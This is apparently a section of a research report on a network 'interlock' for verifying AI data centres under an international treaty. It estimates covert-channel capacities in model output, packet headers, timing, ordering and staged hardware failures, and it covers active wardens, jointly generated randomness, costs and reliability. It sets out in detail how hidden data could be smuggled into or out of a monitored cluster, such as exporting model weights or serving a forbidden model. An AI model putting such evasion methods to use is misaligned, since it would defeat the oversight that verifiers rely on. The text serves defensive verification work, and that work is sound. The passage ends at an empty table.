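The smaller cluster accounts for only a factor of four in the gap between the low and high estimates. At 0.1 bits per token, its text would still leak 10 megabits per second. To keep the text's share below 100 bits per second, recomputation would have to leave less than one bit of hidden information per million tokens. The low estimate therefore applies to a system where exact replay already works almost perfectly and the rest of the traffic has been cleaned up, while the high estimate reflects what the 2025 detector achieves on a busy cluster.

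Neither estimate was measured in a real data centre. The 0.5% behind the high estimate comes from an experiment, but that experiment used a 30-billion-parameter model and ordinary prompts. nacicankaya calls the figures in the note "informed guesses at best", because no data on the actual mix of traffic was available.

The channel's capacity determines what a prover could do with it. At 100 bits per second, exporting a terabyte would take about 2,500 years. Secretly serving a forbidden model needs much less bandwidth than exporting it, since a compact code for one token takes 16 to 32 bits. A channel of 40 megabits per second could therefore carry 1.25 to 2.5 million tokens per second from a hidden model. At 100 bits per second, it could carry only three to six tokens per second, which is too few for a business but enough for hundreds of short reports a day.

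### What the prover can send in

None of these limits apply to information entering the cluster. Customers can write anything and upload pictures, sound and documents, so there is no computation to compare their messages against. Cankaya and colleagues explicitly leave incoming information unconstrained.

Prompts could carry a large amount of hidden data into a cluster. nacicankaya estimates that a pod of 256 GPUs receives about 1.8 megabytes of prompts per second. At that rate, 200,000 GPUs would receive about 11 gigabits per second. If 1% of this were hidden data, a forbidden model of one terabyte could enter in about 20 hours. Instructions for a secret task would need far less data.

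The design relies on checking outputs to make hidden incoming messages harmless. If the declared model just repeats a hidden message, the prover learns nothing new from the output. If the accelerators use the message for a secret computation, the prover still has to get the result out past the check. A later check can also cover suspicious uploads, although data hidden in a picture may be impossible to recognise.

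This defence is still weak when the result is only a few bits long. Cankaya and colleagues mention that a device could rewrite prompts and media files so that they keep their meaning but lose any hidden data. They leave the idea for future work because it could make the service worse. For example, a customer who asks a model to find a misplaced comma in a program needs the model to receive the program exactly as written.

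## How does the interlock remove hidden signals when neither side trusts the device?

Recomputing an answer can verify its text but not the packets that carry it. A packet's port number, send time and position in the queue don't depend on the model, so the prover can use them to send a hidden message that checking the text later would not reveal. The interlock has to remove such messages as the traffic passes through.

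The most detailed plan for removing hidden signals is the Secure Gateway Device of Cankaya and colleagues. It overwrites the header fields that a sender can choose freely, buffers the packets, releases them on a fixed schedule, and hashes their payloads. A separate stage then changes the timing of the hashes, because the verifier's equipment could hide messages too.

### Active wardens

Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, writes that the idea of such hidden messages began as a way to cheat in systems for verifying arms control treaties, such as a ban on nuclear tests. In these systems, monitoring equipment sends messages out of a host country. The host holds a key to read each message and check that it contains only the agreed data. Simmons showed that the sender could secretly have two encryption keys instead of one, with both encrypted versions of a message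 decrypting to the same text. The host would see nothing unusual, but the receiver would learn one extra bit from which version arrived.

In a 1984 paper, Simmons compared the problem to two prisoners who may write to each other only if a warden can read their letters. A warden who only reads the letters would miss a hidden signal, so an active warden also rewrites them, keeping the meaning and changing whatever else could vary. For network traffic, this means leaving the payload alone and replacing the parts of the header that can vary. According to Cankaya and colleagues, Fisk and colleagues built a software prototype in 2003.

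Xing, Kang and Chen (2020) built *NetWarden*, a much faster warden, from a programmable network switch. They tested it on a server from which an attacker tried to leak a 2,048-bit encryption key. Without a defence, the attacker could hide 16 bits per packet in an identification number, 32 bits per connection in a starting sequence number, and 11 bits per packet in the acknowledgements of received data. NetWarden eliminated all three channels. A fourth channel used the receive window, a field in which a computer announces how much more data it can accept. NetWarden reduced it from 16 bits per packet to two.

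The attacker also tried sending bits by changing the gaps between packets. When the changes exceeded 400 microseconds, the receiver decoded almost every bit correctly without NetWarden but only about half with it, which is no better than guessing. The switch added 3 to 101 nanoseconds of processing time, ran at 99.98 gigabits per second on a 100-gigabit port, and could track up to 200,000 connections.

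These measurements are the best evidence that a warden can keep up with a data-centre link, but the test conditions were easier than those under an AI treaty would be. Xing and colleagues assumed that everyone trusts the warden. NetWarden also disrupts a connection's timing only after a statistical test marks the connection as suspicious. In *Evaluating and mitigating network covert channels in diverse traffic contexts* (Li and Song, 2026), such tests proved unreliable across different applications, and some raised many false alarms on innocent traffic. The Secure Gateway Device avoids this problem by treating every packet the same way.

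The two bits left in the receive window are a bigger concern. A 100-gigabit link full of 200-byte packets carries 62.5 million packets per second, so two bits in each would total 125 megabits per second, about three times the worst-case estimate for information hidden in the model's text. The text would be by far the largest remaining channel, as Cankaya and colleagues expect, only if the warden removed almost all of the receive window's capacity to carry hidden data. Their worked examples deal with ports and sequence numbers, so the window would need its own rule. A gateway that ended each connection and opened a new one on the other side could send its own window value instead of passing on the server's.

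### Rewriting a header without losing the packet

A port number tells a computer which of its connections a packet belongs to. The computer that opens a connection usually picks its own port, and this choice can carry a message. A customer's computer could use port 5000 for a 0 and port 5001 for a 1. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that at 1,000 requests per second, this would carry about 10 megabytes per day into the data centre. When a machine inside opens a connection to the outside, it can typically choose from 28,232 ports, so each connection can carry almost 15 bits.

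The warden replaces the chosen port with a random one and records both in a table. When a reply arrives, the warden looks up the original port and restores it, so neither computer detects the change. It also checks that the reply comes from the port the request was sent to, because the answering computer could otherwise send a hidden signal by choosing a different port.

The warden has to do more work for TCP, the protocol that delivers most data-centre traffic. TCP numbers every byte of a connection, starting from a value that the sender picks. The warden replaces this value, so it has to shift every later number by the same amount. If the server starts at 5,000 and the warden changes this to 8,000, the warden adds 3,000 to each outgoing sequence number and subtracts 3,000 from each returning acknowledgement. This takes about 200 bytes of memory per connection.

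The number of connections the device must handle depends on where it sits. The data centre used earlier to estimate storage produces 200 million tokens per second, and each answer is generated at 10 to 100 tokens per second, so the data centre could be generating 2 to 20 million answers at once. If each answer had its own connection, the total would far exceed NetWarden's limit of 200,000. Cankaya and colleagues assume only about a thousand simultaneous connections, which would require the gateway to bundle many conversations into each one. They also suggest splitting the work among many devices, perhaps one per pod. A pod of 256 accelerators would be generating roughly 5,000 to 50,000 answers at once, which one switch could handle.

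### Random numbers that neither side can choose

Some fields have an obvious neutral value. For example, the warden can set padding, the meaningless bits that fill up a short packet, to zero. Starting sequence numbers need random values instead, because anyone who can predict them may be able to insert false packets into a connection or take it over.

But whoever supplies the random values could use them to send a message, as with freely chosen session keys. Cankaya and colleagues therefore have the prover and the verifier produce the numbers together, using a coin-flip protocol. Each side's generator picks a number and sends the other side a commitment to it. Once both commitments have arrived, the generators reveal their numbers and combine them with XOR, which gives 1 wherever their bits differ and 0 wherever they agree. If the prover picked 1011 and the verifier picked 0110, the result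 is 1101.

The commitments stop either side from adjusting its number after seeing the other's. The result is random as long as at least one of the numbers is. A sabotaged generator on one side therefore does no harm if the other side's works properly.

The two sides prepare these numbers in bulk, so no packet has to wait for one. The warden uses them in order, which stops either party from skipping a number it doesn't like. The prover could still use up an unwanted number by opening a connection it doesn't need, though the extra connection would appear in the traffic. Either side could also foresee an unwelcome result and, before revealing its number, pretend that its generator had failed. The two sides would have to agree to count such failures and investigate if there were too many.

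### Timing, order and failures

Releasing packets on a fixed schedule hides the gaps between them, but the prover can still choose how many packets to send in each period. Cankaya and colleagues consider a buffer that collects packets for 10 milliseconds. In that time, a 100-gigabit link can carry one billion bits. At 1,600 bits per packet, this is up to 625,000 packets, and the choice of how many to send conveys

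log₂ 625,000 ≈ 19 bits per window.

With 100 windows per second, the channel carries about 1,900 bits per second, so exporting 500 gigabytes would take about 66 years. A longer buffer reduces the rate because the bits per window increase very slowly with the window's length. Collecting packets for 100 milliseconds gives about 23 bits per window, or 226 bits per second, but packets wait longer.

The order of the packets could carry far more. Most research on covert channels considers a single connection, but the prover controls all the connections leaving the cluster and can choose which one sends the next packet. If 1,000 connections share the link equally, each choice carries about 10 bits. At 62.5 million packets per second, the order could carry up to about 620 megabits per second. Only someone who sees the whole stream could read the message, but the prover may well own the equipment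 just beyond the interlock.

To close this channel, the warden gives each connection a fixed number of packets per window and a fixed place in the queue. This also stops the prover from varying the total number of packets. A connection with nothing to send needs filler packets, because its silence would otherwise be a signal. The prover can then convey information mainly by opening and closing connections, which happens much less often than sending packets. Cankaya and colleagues expect these limits to reduce the channel's capacity substantially but don't estimate what remains.

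*NetShaper*, a system that disguises the size and timing of network traffic, is less rigid. It adapts the flow to demand, sets a formal limit on what an observer can learn, and lets the operator trade privacy against delay and bandwidth. However, it is designed to protect honest users from eavesdroppers. A prover who deliberately shapes traffic to signal to an accomplice is a harder case, and someone would have to work out whether a similar limit applies.

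Each of these countermeasures closes only the channel it was built for. Litzinger, Keller and Caviglione (2025), in *Optimization of Warden Network Functions for Mitigating Network Covert Channels*, see this close link between hiding method and defence as a general obstacle, especially in large networks. A warden's rules therefore have to cover every field and pattern a sender can influence.

Hardware failures are a channel that no buffer can remove. The prover can cut off an answer after a chosen number of tokens and blame a broken accelerator. To estimate how often this could happen without arousing suspicion, Cankaya and colleagues use Meta's report of 419 interruptions during 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs. That is about one failure per 50,000 GPU-hours, so a cluster of 200,000 GPUs would have about 96 failures per day. If answers can be up to 8,000 tokens long, the point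 of interruption conveys log₂ 8,000 ≈ 13 bits, and 96 failures convey roughly 1,250 bits per day.

This estimate counts only the point at which an answer stops. The prover can also choose which answers to interrupt. Choosing 96 out of the 17 billion daily requests in the earlier example adds about 29 bits per failure and brings the total to about 4,000 bits, or 500 bytes, per day. That is still far too little to export a model, but enough for a short report. The figure of 96 covers only hardware failures and comes from training, because Cankaya and colleagues found no comparable data for inference. If the verifier accepts frequent software errors as normal, the channel's capacity grows accordingly.

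The verifier can look for unusual failure rates in the recorded data. If the remaining capacity is too high, the warden could interrupt some honest answers at random, so that an accomplice couldn't tell which interruptions were signals. The affected customers would receive incomplete answers.

### Chips that neither side can inspect

All of this assumes that the warden works as intended. If it sits behind the gateway, it handles customers' messages in readable form, so a warden that secretly served the verifier could send those messages out disguised as hashes. One that secretly served the prover could leave a header field unchanged or record false hashes. A device that both sides trust would need chips that both sides trust, and neither side can fully inspect a modern chip.

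Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by Ilhan and colleagues that found no single method of checking a chip's design and manufacture gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. An attacker could hide a circuit in a component licensed from another company, or replace the piece of silicon inside a finished package. The *System overview* describes a subtler attack, in which the manufacturer changes the dopants, the impurities that control how silicon conducts electricity. The change adds no circuits and leaves the layout unchanged, so even an electron microscope would probably miss it.

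Securing the main processor wouldn't be enough either, because the parts that turn light from a fibre into bits contain complex processors of their own. The *System overview* estimates that it takes years to make such parts trustworthy even for one country's security agencies.

A field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits the owner configures after buying it, makes sabotage harder because the manufacturer can't easily predict which part of the chip will do what. But some parts, such as the connections to the outside, have fixed positions that an attacker could target. An FPGA is a good choice when one side has to trust the device, but it doesn't give two rivals a device they can both trust.

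### Three decades of trying in nuclear arms control

Nuclear inspectors face the same problem when confirming that a warhead is real. CIVET, the warhead inspection system described earlier, is an early information barrier, a device that shows only whether an object passed inspection. The host country needs to know that the device can't leak the radiation measurement, while the inspectors need to know that it has no hidden switch that lets a fake warhead pass.

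*Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) reviews almost thirty years of prototypes and concludes that none met both needs at once. Many developers praised simplicity but built complicated devices. One American system consisted of five computers, and its successor ran a version of Windows XP.

The equipment actually used did a much easier job. *A Modular Approach to Trusted System Design for Arms Control Treaty Verification* (Polack, Brubaker and colleagues, 2020) reports that only one radiation detector had been used in a treaty limiting nuclear weapons. Inspectors used it, a simple neutron counter, under the New START treaty between the United States and Russia to confirm that an object was not a nuclear weapon. The counter only has to show that the radiation stays below an agreed level, so it doesn't need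 to process any warhead secrets.

Kütt and Glaser's solution was to use the 6502, a 1970s processor that powered early home computers. It has only 4,237 transistors, while modern processors have billions. Kütt said in Princeton Engineering's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019) that scientists "can literally check every transistor in the circuit". It is also hard to believe that anyone sabotaged the chip in the 1970s to defeat an inspection device that nobody had yet designed. Using a processor of this type in an Apple IIe, Kütt and Glaser could detect small differences between radioactive sources in two to three minutes.

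This approach is too slow for hashing network traffic. The Apple needs about 50 microseconds to record one pulse from the radiation detector, and more than 3,000 packets can pass through a 100-gigabit link in that time. A chip this simple might still be useful for tasks that don't need speed, such as comparing two short results.

Another method is to build many copies of a device and let the monitoring side choose some at random to inspect privately. Los Alamos National Laboratory lists random selection, joint design and agreed manufacturing methods as options in its slides on equipment for nuclear treaties, but calls random selection complex and expensive. Random selection deters a party from rigging a large share of the devices if the inspection can find the fault, but an inspection might miss altered dopants.

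### Watching the device instead of trusting it

The Secure Gateway Device does not need a chip that both sides trust. Each side supplies the processors it relies on, and the other side monitors their output. Both sides need to trust only a few simple optical parts.

The most important of these is the passive splitter. In its simplest form, it is two glass fibres fused together so that part of the light from one passes into the other. It contains no electronics, and either side can examine it under a microscope. If that isn't enough, the *System overview* suggests keeping the parts easy to replace, so that either side can take one to a laboratory on short notice.

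A splitter lets the prover compare each outgoing hash with its own calculation. A match shows that the message contains the right bits, but the verifier's laser could still add a signal through tiny changes in timing, colour or polarisation (the direction in which the light waves vibrate).

The hash passes through a second device, which belongs to the prover and removes such signals. This device turns the light into an electrical signal, stores the bits, and resends them with its own laser at times that the verifier's processor can't influence, so only the bits get through. Because the prover's device could change or drop a hash, another splitter behind it returns a copy to the verifier's processor. If the copy differs from what the processor sent, the verifier's side knows that someone has tampered with the hash.

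The same principle applies to the rewritten headers. Either side can detect a wrong value because both know which random number comes next and see the packets that leave the warden.

Polack and colleagues propose a similar idea for radiation detectors, a chain of simple modules through which data flows in only one direction. The parties could supply alternating modules, so that each controls what goes into the other's modules and sees what comes out. The one-way flow prevents a later module, which may have access to secret results, from sending an earlier module a command to change its behaviour.

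The interlock design also uses one-way links, for instance to carry the verifier's requests into the auditing environment. Each link has a laser only at the sending end and a light sensor only at the receiving end. An optical isolator, which lets light through in only one direction, sits between the two ends. Splitters on both sides of the isolator let the prover watch for any light going the wrong way.

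### One false hash

Monitoring can detect a leak without stopping it. A 256-bit hash is the same size as a 256-bit encryption key, so if such a key crossed the link in readable form, a rigged processor could send it to the verifier in place of a single hash. The prover would notice the mismatch, but the verifier would already have the key. The verifier could blame a hardware fault, because a hash spoiled by one flipped bit looks as random as a disguised key.

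The prover could prevent this by releasing each hash only after its own calculation gives the same result. Its re-timing device has to hold the hashes briefly anyway. TrustGuard, an earlier research project discussed in the *System overview*, uses a similar design. It places a small device called a sentry between a processor and the outside world. The sentry repeats the processor's arithmetic and holds back each output until it has checked the steps that produced it. The researchers built a prototype and described its circuits in only 3,543 lines of code, few enough that a mathematical proof of its correctness may be feasible.

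But being able to hold back hashes would also let the prover block a correct hash and claim that the verifier's processor had made a mistake.

The prover could also attack the verifier's processor, since it sits in the prover's building. Switching it off would achieve little, because the verifier would notice that the hashes had stopped. A successful attack would have to make the processor produce hashes that still matched the prover's records when the verifier checked them later. The *System overview* also proposes comparing the results of several processors from different suppliers, as in the auditing environment. It doesn't yet explain how to install this equipment securely or power it without relying on the prover.

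### When the two sides' processors disagree

If the two sides calculate different hashes for the same traffic, the verifier needs to find out. The *System overview* lists a secure alarm for this case as an open problem. The prover has a reason to block the alarm. The alarm is also a new path out of the building, and the verifier's processor could trigger it to send a bit of secret information each time.

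If the verifier expects a hash at fixed intervals, a missing hash could serve as the alarm without another cable. Cankaya suggests in the *System overview* that the taps could also sign a running summary of all the hashes they have produced, so the verifier could later see whether any had disappeared on the way. These measures would reveal that a disagreement took place, but not who caused it.

The two sides also have to decide what happens to the traffic during a disagreement. If it keeps flowing, the prover can stage a disagreement and send out data without a valid record. If it stops, the verifier's processor can shut down the prover's business by reporting false hashes. One compromise would be to let the traffic continue briefly while the prover stores a full copy for a joint investigation. The prover would then have to show that the copy was complete, which the hashes would normally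 prove.

### What exists so far

Nobody has built the whole device. Cankaya and colleagues simulated their warden in Python, a slow programming language, and it processed about 39 megabits per second. A 100-gigabit link is about 2,500 times faster. They cite NetWarden and other existing equipment as evidence that specialised hardware can close this gap.

Several of the components are already in commercial use. Stock exchanges, for example, use FPGA-based taps to record trading precisely, and the German exchange operator Deutsche Börse installed 60 of them in Frankfurt. These taps have to withstand traders who want to hide what they are doing. But the exchange trusts its own equipment, so its experience provides little evidence about how well a device shared by two rivals would work.

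The fastest warden so far, NetWarden, runs on a switch that its owner can reprogram. For a treaty, Cankaya would prefer a warden built into the circuits of an FPGA, with no software for an attacker to change. As of the *System overview*, nobody had made one, and he considers building it the task most ready for engineers to start on.

Cankaya and colleagues propose a small first demonstration with one server running a model, one FPGA-based gateway and one server for checking the records. This would be enough to measure how many bits still get through in the packets' headers, timing and order, which so far has only been estimated. Testing the protection against both sides would take two teams of attackers, one trying to smuggle data past the gateway for the prover and the other trying to steal the prover's secrets through the hashes.

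## What does an interlock cost in delay, money and reliability?

An interlock at the edge of a data centre costs very little compared with the computers behind it, because chatbots send little data. nacicankaya estimates from the speeds DeepSeek reported for its own servers that the 256-accelerator pod in the earlier example produces 385,000 tokens per second and sends about 0.77 gigabits per second. An ordinary 10-gigabit network card could monitor that traffic using less than 10% of its capacity. A data centre with 200,000 accelerators has about 780 such pods, which together send about 600 gigabits per second.

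Generating images makes little difference here. In nacicankaya's tests on H100s, a fast image generator produced about 300 times as much data per GPU-hour as a language model. But the packaging around each token adds so much data to text traffic that the two end up at a similar order of magnitude, especially if the operator compresses the images.

To allow for other traffic, nacicankaya bases his price on a hundred times the chatbot load, or 60 terabits per second. If each device handles 400 gigabits per second, the job takes 150 FPGAs at $5,000 each and 300 transceivers, the modules that convert between light and electrical signals, at $450 each:

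150 × $5,000 + 300 × $450 = $885,000.

Colossus 1, a data centre of that size, cost an estimated $9.3 billion, so the taps would add roughly 0.01% to the cost. For the chatbot traffic alone, two FPGAs and four transceivers would be enough, and they would cost less than $12,000 in total.

These prices cover only parts, not the guards and inspections needed to stop anyone from running a cable around the interlock. A complete gateway would also need random-number generators, processors for both sides, and memory for delayed packets. The memory would add little, since 100 milliseconds of traffic on a full 100-gigabit link takes up only 1.25 gigabytes. Even if these additions made the hardware ten times as expensive, it would cost about 0.1% as much as the facility, and less than the disks for the records. Development is also cheap compared with the facility. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration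 device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, with the parts costing less than the salaries.

### Delay for customers

Cankaya and colleagues would hold each packet in a buffer for 10 to 100 milliseconds to hide its timing. A model takes about 30 milliseconds to generate a token, and the buffer doesn't slow this down because the model generates the next token while the last one is still being held.

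At about 33 tokens per second, a 2,000-token answer takes 60 seconds to generate. If the interlock holds the question for 100 milliseconds and each part of the answer for another 100, the last token arrives after 60.2 seconds. If it releases tokens every 100 milliseconds, the customer sees three or four appear at a time, and the text still arrives much faster than most people read.

The delay matters more when the answer is short or when many exchanges follow one another. A service that returns a single token, for example to mark a message as spam, would take about 230 milliseconds instead of 30. In a spoken conversation, an extra fifth of a second before every reply could be noticeable. When an AI agent calls a tool outside the building, the interlock delays both the request and the result. A thousand such calls in sequence would add 20 seconds with a 10-millisecond buffer and 200 seconds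 with a 100-millisecond one. An extra 200 seconds would matter little in a job lasting several hours, but it would make a five-minute job much longer. The operator could avoid some of the delay by moving common tools behind the interlock.

Large file transfers could also slow down, because a TCP sender pauses when it has too much unacknowledged data. If a connection allows one megabyte of unacknowledged data and the interlock adds 100 milliseconds to the round trip, the connection can't exceed 10 megabytes per second. Engineers can allow more unacknowledged data or use many connections at once.

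The buffer would be a serious problem for one proposal for removing hidden messages from text, in which a device outside the cluster picks each token. The model can't continue until it receives the device's choice, so the delay recurs with every token. The round trip takes only microseconds, but if the messages had to wait 10 milliseconds in the buffer each way, a token would take 50 milliseconds instead of 30. To avoid this, the device would have to sit on the cluster's side of the buffer.

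### Delay between accelerators

Accelerators that share one model also have to wait for each other. Suppose the model has 60 layers and its accelerators exchange results twice per layer, or 120 times per token. A 10-millisecond buffer on these links would add 1.2 seconds to every token and make the model about 40 times slower. An active warden like the one proposed for the edge is therefore impractical on these links. A passive splitter is much more suitable because it adds almost no delay.

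Copper links can't use splitters. Retimers could be used instead, but each adds about 60 nanoseconds of delay. nacicankaya expects a longer delay on the newest links, where the signal needs more processing. Even 60 nanoseconds is longer than the delay from the cable itself, since a signal travels about 12 metres of cable in that time and the copper cables in a rack are at most 3 to 5 metres long.

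nacicankaya considers this delay significant, but its effect depends on the work. In the 60-layer example, two retimers on the path of every exchange would add about 14 microseconds per token, or 0.05%. The loss would be larger for a faster model, or for a program that sends many small messages and waits for each reply. For ordinary text generation, the need for a manufacturer's cooperation looks like a bigger obstacle than the delay.

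### How much light can a splitter take?

A splitter diverts light that the receiver at the far end may need. Engineers measure such losses in decibels (dB), which add up along the link. Splitting the light equally between two fibres causes a 3 dB loss in each, plus some extra loss in the splitter and its connectors, according to FOA's *Testing Fiber Optic Couplers, Splitters Or Other Passive Devices*. In general, a splitter that lets a fraction *f* of the light continue causes a loss of −10 log₁₀ *f* dB on the original link.

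The table adds 0.3 dB for imperfections and for joining the fibres, following nacicankaya's assumptions.

| Light to receiver / recorder | Loss from the split | Total loss on the original link |
|---|---|---|
| 95% / 5% | 0.22 dB | 0.52 dB |
| 90% / 10% | 0.46 dB | 0.76 dB |
| 70% / 30% | 1.55 dB | 1.85 dB |
| 50% / 50% | 3.01 dB | 3.31 dB |

The type of fibre partly determines whether a link can tolerate this loss. Single-mode fibre has a core about 9 micrometres wide, which gives the light only one path and lets it travel long distances. Multimode fibre has a core of about 50 micrometres and works with cheaper lasers, but only over short distances.

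The specification for a common type of 400-gigabit single-mode link may allow as little as 2.7 dB of signal loss. Four connectors use 1.4 dB, and 100 metres of fibre use 0.04 dB. Adding a 90/10 splitter leaves a margin of 0.5 dB, and a 95/5 splitter leaves 0.74 dB. nacicankaya lists both splitters as feasible for single-mode links between pods, but also classes any margin from 0.5 to 1.5 dB as marginal. Removing two connectors would add 0.7 dB to either margin.

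Splitters already on the market may take too much light. Profitap's *High Density Modular TAP* offers modules with 50/50, 60/40 and 70/30 splits, and even the 70/30 split would push this link over its limit. The interlock needs splitters that take less light, which makes the copied signal harder to read.

A tapped multimode fibre link keeps working only if the splitter sends 95% of the light to the original receiver and 5% to the recorder, and only if the cable runs directly between the two machines without the usual patch panels. That 5% is too little light for the recorder, and no suitable amplifier exists for the wavelength these links use. Tapping them would usually mean replacing the fibre and transceivers with single-mode ones.

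These calculations assume that every link meets its specification, but Meta's 2025 measurements of its own data centres show that some links receive much less light than most. Lasers also weaken with age. From these data, nacicankaya concludes that even a 0.5 dB loss would measurably increase failures across a large fleet. Meta counts interruptions caused by links as well as failed parts, because a momentary fault can disrupt a training job in which all the accelerators are waiting for each other. A splitter could therefore disrupt training even if it never causes a permanent failure.

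Taking only 5% of the light would protect the original link better but could leave the recorder with too little. On a 400-gigabit link, each of the parallel signals starts with about 1 to 2 milliwatts, so a 90/10 splitter gives the recorder 0.1 to 0.2 milliwatts. The best suitable laboratory receiver nacicankaya cites needs about 0.11 milliwatts, so it would fail with the weakest lasers. More sensitive receivers already in production need about 0.06 milliwatts, so they would work with a 90/10 split and, for most of the range of laser power, with a 95/5 split. At the signalling speed of the coming 1.6-terabit links, the best ordinary receiver in published results needs about 0.33 milliwatts. Recorders on those links will probably need an amplifier, and nacicankaya isn't sure that the amplified signal will be clean enough to read.

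### The price of tapping internal networks

nacicankaya's target for all taps is less than 5% of the cost of the monitored computers, and ideally less than 1%. His estimates for the internal networks mostly meet the stricter target, but they are much higher than the estimate for the edge. The last column applies his percentages to a facility the size of Colossus 1.

| Position | What the taps record | Share of facility cost | Cost for a $9.3 billion facility |
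|---|---|---|---|
| Edge, at 100 times chatbot traffic | Hashes of all traffic | 0.01% | $0.9 million |
| Storage network | Hashes of all traffic | 0.3–0.5% | $28–47 million |
| Compute links between pods | Random samples | 0.2% | About $19 million |
| Deeper optical levels of the compute network | Random samples | Up to 1.5% | Up to $140 million |

Storage traffic comes in bursts. DeepSeek's storage system reached about 40 gigabytes per second but averaged about 3. Several pods can therefore share a set of taps that would be too slow if they all used the network at full speed. nacicankaya budgets $15,000 to $30,000 per pod for FPGAs and $20,000 to $30,000 for receivers, while the pod itself costs about $12 million. If the existing transceivers are unsuitable, new ones would add about $40,000 and raise the total to between 0.6% and 0.8% of the pod's cost.

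The saving depends on the operator never letting all the storage links run at full speed together. nacicankaya calls this a minor constraint, which is probably true in normal operation. But after a power cut, many pods may need to reload their models at once, and the taps could lengthen the restart.

The sampler for compute links costs about $25,000 per pod, including $10,000 to $15,000 for the optical switch. Deeper in the network, the main expense is replacing multimode equipment with single-mode. Choosing single-mode equipment when ordering the data centre would add about 0.1% to its cost, while a full replacement later would add about 1%. A country that expects to accept such inspections could save a lot by ordering single-mode equipment now.

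Manufacturers would also have to make enough optical switches. Today's stock of accelerators, equivalent to about 15 million H100s, would fill about 58,600 pods, each needing one switch. The industry made about 10,000 optical switches in 2023, and an older forecast expected just over 50,000 per year by 2029. At that rate, it would take almost eight years to make nacicankaya's worldwide total of 390,600 switches, which corresponds to the 100 million H100 equivalents expected by 2027. More recent forecasts are higher, and he thinks manufacturers could expand production if demand grew. He expects installation under a treaty to start with taps at the edge, then extend to the storage network over several months to a year and to the compute network over several years.

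### When the interlock fails

If all traffic has to cross an active device, the cluster goes offline when the device stops. nacicankaya gives the example of a pod whose 50 billion tokens per day sell at $2 per million, so a day's outage costs $100,000. At 385,000 tokens per second, the pod would produce 33 billion tokens per day, worth about $67,000. At that rate, a failure that disconnected all 780 pods would cost about $2.2 million per hour, more than twice the estimated price of all the edge taps.

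Giving each pod its own device limits the damage from a single failure to one pod. Installing a spare for every device also reduces outages. If traffic must pass through five devices in a row, and each is out of service 0.1% of the time (8.8 hours per year), the traffic would stop for about 44 hours per year. If each device had a spare that took over immediately, and failures were independent, the expected outage would fall to less than three minutes per year. The actual outage could be longer, because a bad software update or a power cut could stop a device and its spare at the same time.

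nacicankaya expects reliability to be manageable, since the rest of the data centre's network is more complicated than the taps and already works reliably. He gives no measured failure rate for an interlock. At these prices, however, an operator could afford several spares.

Niagara Networks' *network tap* describes active taps with circuitry that keeps traffic flowing when the tap loses power. That suits a company monitoring its own network, but under a treaty, the prover could cut the power and send data out unrecorded. An interlock at the edge therefore has to block traffic when it fails, so it needs better backup than an ordinary tap. The spare must also record everything from the moment it takes over, or data could leave unrecorded after the switch.

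A passive splitter needs no power, so traffic continues even if the recorder behind it fails. On a sampled internal link, losing the recorder for an hour only reduces the number of samples. But if the prover can tell when the recorder is off, it can wait for an outage to send traffic it wants to hide, so the verifier needs to treat repeated failures as suspicious.

### What engineers have built and measured

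Equipment that captures traffic at full speed is already on sale. LDA's NeoTap X records 100-gigabit links with timestamps precise to 100 picoseconds, and Napatech sells cards that capture two 200-gigabit streams without loss. The German company Infodas makes an FPGA-based network card approved for information classified as secret by Germany, the EU and NATO. The speed and some of the security therefore already exist, but each of these products, like the stock-exchange taps, is used by an owner who trusts it.

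Rewriting traffic for two rivals is less advanced. The Python simulation of the Secure Gateway Device processed about 39 megabits per second, only a twentieth of the chatbot traffic from one pod. Cankaya and colleagues point to Google's Espresso system, in which software on one ordinary server processed 37 gigabits per second with little effect on the processor. That is enough for the chatbot traffic of about 48 pods, so the simulation's low speed probably isn't a fundamental limit. But Espresso directs traffic between networks and doesn't perform all the gateway's tasks.

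Amodo Design's hashing tests are encouraging for the edge. The 32-core server that kept up with 1,500-byte packets was processing about 33 million per second. When packets were 512 bytes or less, no hash function the company tried could keep up. One-token packets are this small, but a pod sends only 385,000 of them per second. If a smaller packet takes no longer to hash than a larger one, about ten such servers could hash the chatbot output of all 780 pods.

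Inside the data centre, the same method would take up far too much space. Amodo Design estimates that each link would need a server two rack units high, and some inspection plans cover more than 10,000 links. A pod with 256 outgoing links would need 256 monitoring servers for its 32 compute servers. Sampling one link at a time avoids this, as long as the splitters and the optical switch work.

Amodo Design also tried a cheaper device, NVIDIA's BlueField-3, a network card with its own processor. The card can receive 400 gigabits per second, but its built-in encryption hardware hashed only about 162. The card's memory limited the speed, because the hardware reads each packet from memory and then writes the whole packet back with the hash. The card's general-purpose processor was also too slow for a 400-gigabit link.

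The company concluded that some plans will probably need FPGAs or purpose-built chips, but it hadn't yet tested an FPGA. nacicankaya's price estimates already assume FPGAs. He bases the estimates on published circuits, twelve of which could hash about 410 gigabits per second using 13% of a mid-range FPGA. With the circuits that read packet headers, the total would be less than a quarter of the chip. This is good evidence that the chip is large enough, but nobody has yet measured the speed or power use of the complete tap.

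Sarbakysh and Moskvin date Ulyssean's physical prototype to 2025 and Amodo Design's to 2026. The paper on *Fides*, an open-source software testbed for a tap that hashes inference traffic, summarises Amodo Design's status report on the wider effort to build taps and check records by recomputation. Of the report's 17 engineering tasks, 4 were active, 6 had not started and 7 were not on track.

Testing against determined attackers is among the least developed parts of the field, according to the same status report, as cited in Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*. Lucid Computing plans 18 months of such tests, in which one team builds a system and another tries to break it. The first design includes a programmable network card and a traffic shaper to monitor and restrict data entering and leaving the server. It also relies on secure enclaves in the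 processors, so the tests will cover a different arrangement from a gateway that needs no mutually trusted chips.

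## Could a cluster communicate around the interlock or work in secret behind it?

An interlock's record is complete only if no other path leads into or out of the cluster. The *System overview* assumes that no such path exists. Suppose a pod answers customers through the monitored link while a hidden transmitter in one of its racks sends out the results of a secret task. Every recorded hash would still be genuine, and every recomputed answer would match. Checking more samples wouldn't help, because the verifier can sample only what crossed the interlock.

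Even if the cluster is sealed, the result of undeclared work can be short enough to fit in the few hidden bits that any interlock lets through. The verifier therefore also needs evidence of what the chips were doing.

### The physical paths

MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (Cankaya, 2026) surveys the media that could carry data past an interlock. Most of the rates below come from short-range laboratory experiments, so they show only the scale of the problem.

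| Medium | Rate | Main defences |
|---|---|---|
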